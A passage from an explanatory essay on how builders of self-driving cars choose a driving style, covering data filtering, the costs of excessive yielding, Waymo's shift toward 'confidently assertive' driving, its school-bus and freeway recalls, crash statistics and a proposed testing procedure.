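A builder could copy only considerate, law-abiding drivers, but they are hard to identify. Crashes are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safe driving. At Waymo's overall estimate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average person who drives 10,000 miles a year would average one every 26 years. Over five years, about 83 percent of average drivers would have no injury crashes, compared with 69 percent of drivers who crash twice as often.

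Following distances, braking and yielding come up on every trip, so they distinguish between drivers much better. The builder still has to decide what counts as good driving. Trained drivers lost points for slowing out of caution under the automatic score that Song and colleagues examined, so a filter based on that score would have discarded some of the most careful driving.

Most people are considerate in some encounters and pushy in others, so filtering out pushy encounters wastes less data than filtering out whole drivers. But this can remove the situations in which courtesy is hardest. Suppose a dataset has 80 merges in light traffic, of which 4 are pushy, and 20 in dense traffic, of which 16 are pushy. Deleting the pushy ones leaves 76 light merges and 4 dense ones. Dense traffic shrinks from 20 percent of the data to 5 percent, and the policy learns little about what to do there.

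Counting each of the four considerate dense merges five times would restore the balance but wouldn't add variety. For that, the builder needs more recordings of considerate merging in dense traffic, perhaps from drivers hired to demonstrate it. But a few hired drivers would bring their own quirks, as the four operators who recorded all of SCAND may have done.

### More courtesy than people show

The third choice is to set the courtesy weight above the human level, which Sun and colleagues suggest particularly for cars without passengers. Delaying an empty robotaxi doesn't make any passengers late, and even when a car has passengers, the machine driving it doesn't get angry at repeated delays. Krügel and Uhl's survey also suggests that people would accept some sacrifice for other road users.

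Waymo's robotaxis used to drive much like this. Bindley (2025) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other car go first. It would also let in drivers who were trying to get around a car turning left. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. She had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

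### What too much yielding costs

Delay rises steeply with caution. Suppose a car wants to turn onto a road where cars pass at random, one every m seconds on average, and nobody lets it in. If it needs a gap of t seconds, its average wait is

m × (e^(t/m) − 1) − t

With a car every 5 seconds, the results are as follows.

| Gap the car insists on | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
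| 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 38 seconds |

Raising the required gap from 8 to 12 seconds more than triples the wait. If a car that required a 12-second gap arrived every 30 seconds, the queue would keep growing. This is a milder form of the freezing robot problem, because the car does eventually move, but its caution delays the people behind it.

Yielding to one person can be discourteous to everyone else. A car that stops to let a driver out of a side street might save that driver 12 seconds. If the stop delays the car's own passenger and the drivers of four cars behind by 4 seconds each, those five people lose 20 seconds in total. A courtesy term that counts only the driver in the side street would still reward the stop.

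Unexpected politeness can also confuse people. When two cars reach a four-way stop together, the usual American rule is that the car on the right goes first. If a robot car on the right waits anyway, the other driver has to guess whether it is letting them go first, has broken down or hasn't detected them. After a few seconds, both may start at once.

People can learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way. Suppose pushing in saves a driver 3 seconds if the other car yields, but causes a fright as bad as losing 20 seconds if it doesn't. Pushing in is then worthwhile only if the other car yields more than about 87 percent of the time, so it isn't worthwhile among human drivers who yield 80 percent of the time, but it is with a robot that always yields. The merging planner described earlier, which selects the driver most likely to tolerate being cut off, would also select such a robot.

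A less courteous setting can stop the car from giving way before it has to, but it can't remove this incentive completely, because any safe car brakes for someone who pushes in hard enough. These numbers are invented, and the real size of the problem is uncertain. Some pedestrians deliberately blocked Han and colleagues' campus robot, so some people do test a machine, but that doesn't tell us how many would do it every day.

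Blocked traffic has at least drawn lawmakers' attention. Under a California rule, robotaxi companies face penalties if their cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymos were driving more assertively. In June, SFist (2025) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had started rolling forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. By the end of the year, passengers were describing cars that hesitated less, overtook sooner and passed obstacles more closely, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025).

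In other examples Bindley collected, a driver watched two Waymos zigzag between lanes in a tunnel, and a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Another resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without stopping, but Waymo told Bindley that its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

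Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand its service in a city as busy as San Francisco. He also argued that traffic rules sometimes conflict. For example, drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck therefore crosses the line, and Waymos now do the same.

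Ludwick's reasons are plausible, but they are a company's account of its own decision, and Bindley gives no measurements of how much the cautious cars delayed anyone. Bindley also does not attribute the change to imitation or RL, so the article is evidence about the choice of driving style, not about any training method.

"Assertive" also covers two kinds of behavior. Going around a delivery truck frees the drivers waiting behind, so it can be the more courteous choice. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. That saves the car perhaps a second and startles the pedestrian. The argument about blocked traffic supports only the first behavior, and a company could adopt it without the second.

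Critics worry about safety as well as manners. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change bizarre because it makes the cars more like the human drivers they were supposed to improve on. Streetsblog SF (2026) considers the human driver far too low a standard. Both criticisms support strict limits on what a car may copy, but neither addresses Ludwick's point that a car can also cause trouble by waiting.

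### School buses, closed lanes and police signals

The best-documented violations since then happened in the autumn of 2025, when Waymos that had slowed or stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA, one car drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a feature meant as a courtesy, designed to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars waiting for a school bus classified themselves as being in its way, so they moved on.

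The feature had existed before without causing this behavior, so testing the new prediction software on its own might not have revealed the problem. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by mid-November so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of its way. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding to issue the recall.

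The update may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after the company said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools another six. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also examining incidents in Austin.

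California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department cited cars that repeatedly entered active construction zones, even after corrective measures in May, and a car that appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls that each appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerns cars driving into closed freeway lanes. This had happened in 11 incidents since the start of October, none of which involved a collision. The other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the second problem at the end of November.

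These cases show that cars can have a good crash record and still repeatedly break rules that nearly every human driver understands. The more assertive style may not have caused the violations. The school-bus report attributes them to a change in prediction, and a car that passes police on the shoulder may have failed to recognize a roadblock.

The consequences of breaking traffic rules are also growing. When Bindley wrote, police in California couldn't ticket a driverless car. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes a new state law that lets police cite the manufacturer.

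### What the crash figures can settle

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, and 82 percent fewer with any injury, than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. They also had 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

An independent study supports this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, though only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. But its data end in 2024, before the reports of assertive driving.

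Waymo's figures are cumulative, so years of cautious driving could hide a recent decline in safety. Comparing two updates gives a rough check. In June, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had avoided 707 injury crashes through March, an 82 percent reduction. The total through June was 841, also an 82 percent reduction. If the company didn't revise its earlier numbers, then allowing for rounding, its cars had 80 to 86 percent fewer injury crashes from April through June than human drivers would have had. If the more assertive style has made injuries more common, the effect is too small to detect with this comparison.

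Waymos improved on human drivers least in rear-end crashes. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the IIHS data, driverless cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers were, even in the cautious years, when one might expect hesitant cars to be hit more often. They ran into the car ahead 91 percent less often, so most of the remaining rear-end crashes probably involved another vehicle hitting the driverless car.

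These figures don't include the pedestrian startled by an accelerating Waymo, or the children whose school bus a car passed without contact. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where California found the cars hazardous.

### A procedure for builders

These cases suggest an order of work that doesn't depend on the training method.

1. **Filter the demonstrations by encounter.** Remove or down-weight illegal and pushy driving in the data that teaches the robot how to behave, then count what remains in each kind of situation and collect more where little is left. Keep all the original data for predicting and simulating other people, because the robot will still meet drivers who speed and push in.

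2. **Set legal rules as hard limits.** A full stop at a stop sign, a speed limit or a school bus's stop arm shouldn't be a penalty that enough saved time can outweigh. Where rules conflict, write down the exception in advance. A car might cross a double yellow line only to pass a stationary vehicle, only with a clear view of an empty oncoming lane, and only after waiting long enough to be sure that the vehicle isn't about to move. No courtesy feature should be able to override a limit, as the one for buses did. A limit also works only if the car recognizes when it applies, so test it with cones, temporary signs and police hand signals.

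3. **Choose the courtesy level openly.** A weight of 0.8 means nothing to a pedestrian, and "confidently assertive" gives a city nothing to check. Publish measurable targets instead, such as how often the car cuts in when a driver is close behind, how hard it makes others brake, and how long it may hold up a queue. The first two limit pushiness and the third limits excessive yielding. Set them separately for each city after looking at local driving, and ask people who walk and drive there as well as passengers.

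4. **Recheck everything after each update.** Rerun all the scenes, including those that seem to have nothing to do with the change. If a fault appears in one encounter out of a hundred, 300 varied runs have a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once, while 20 runs have only an 18 percent chance. Then watch the cars on the road, and treat a repair as another update that needs the same tests.
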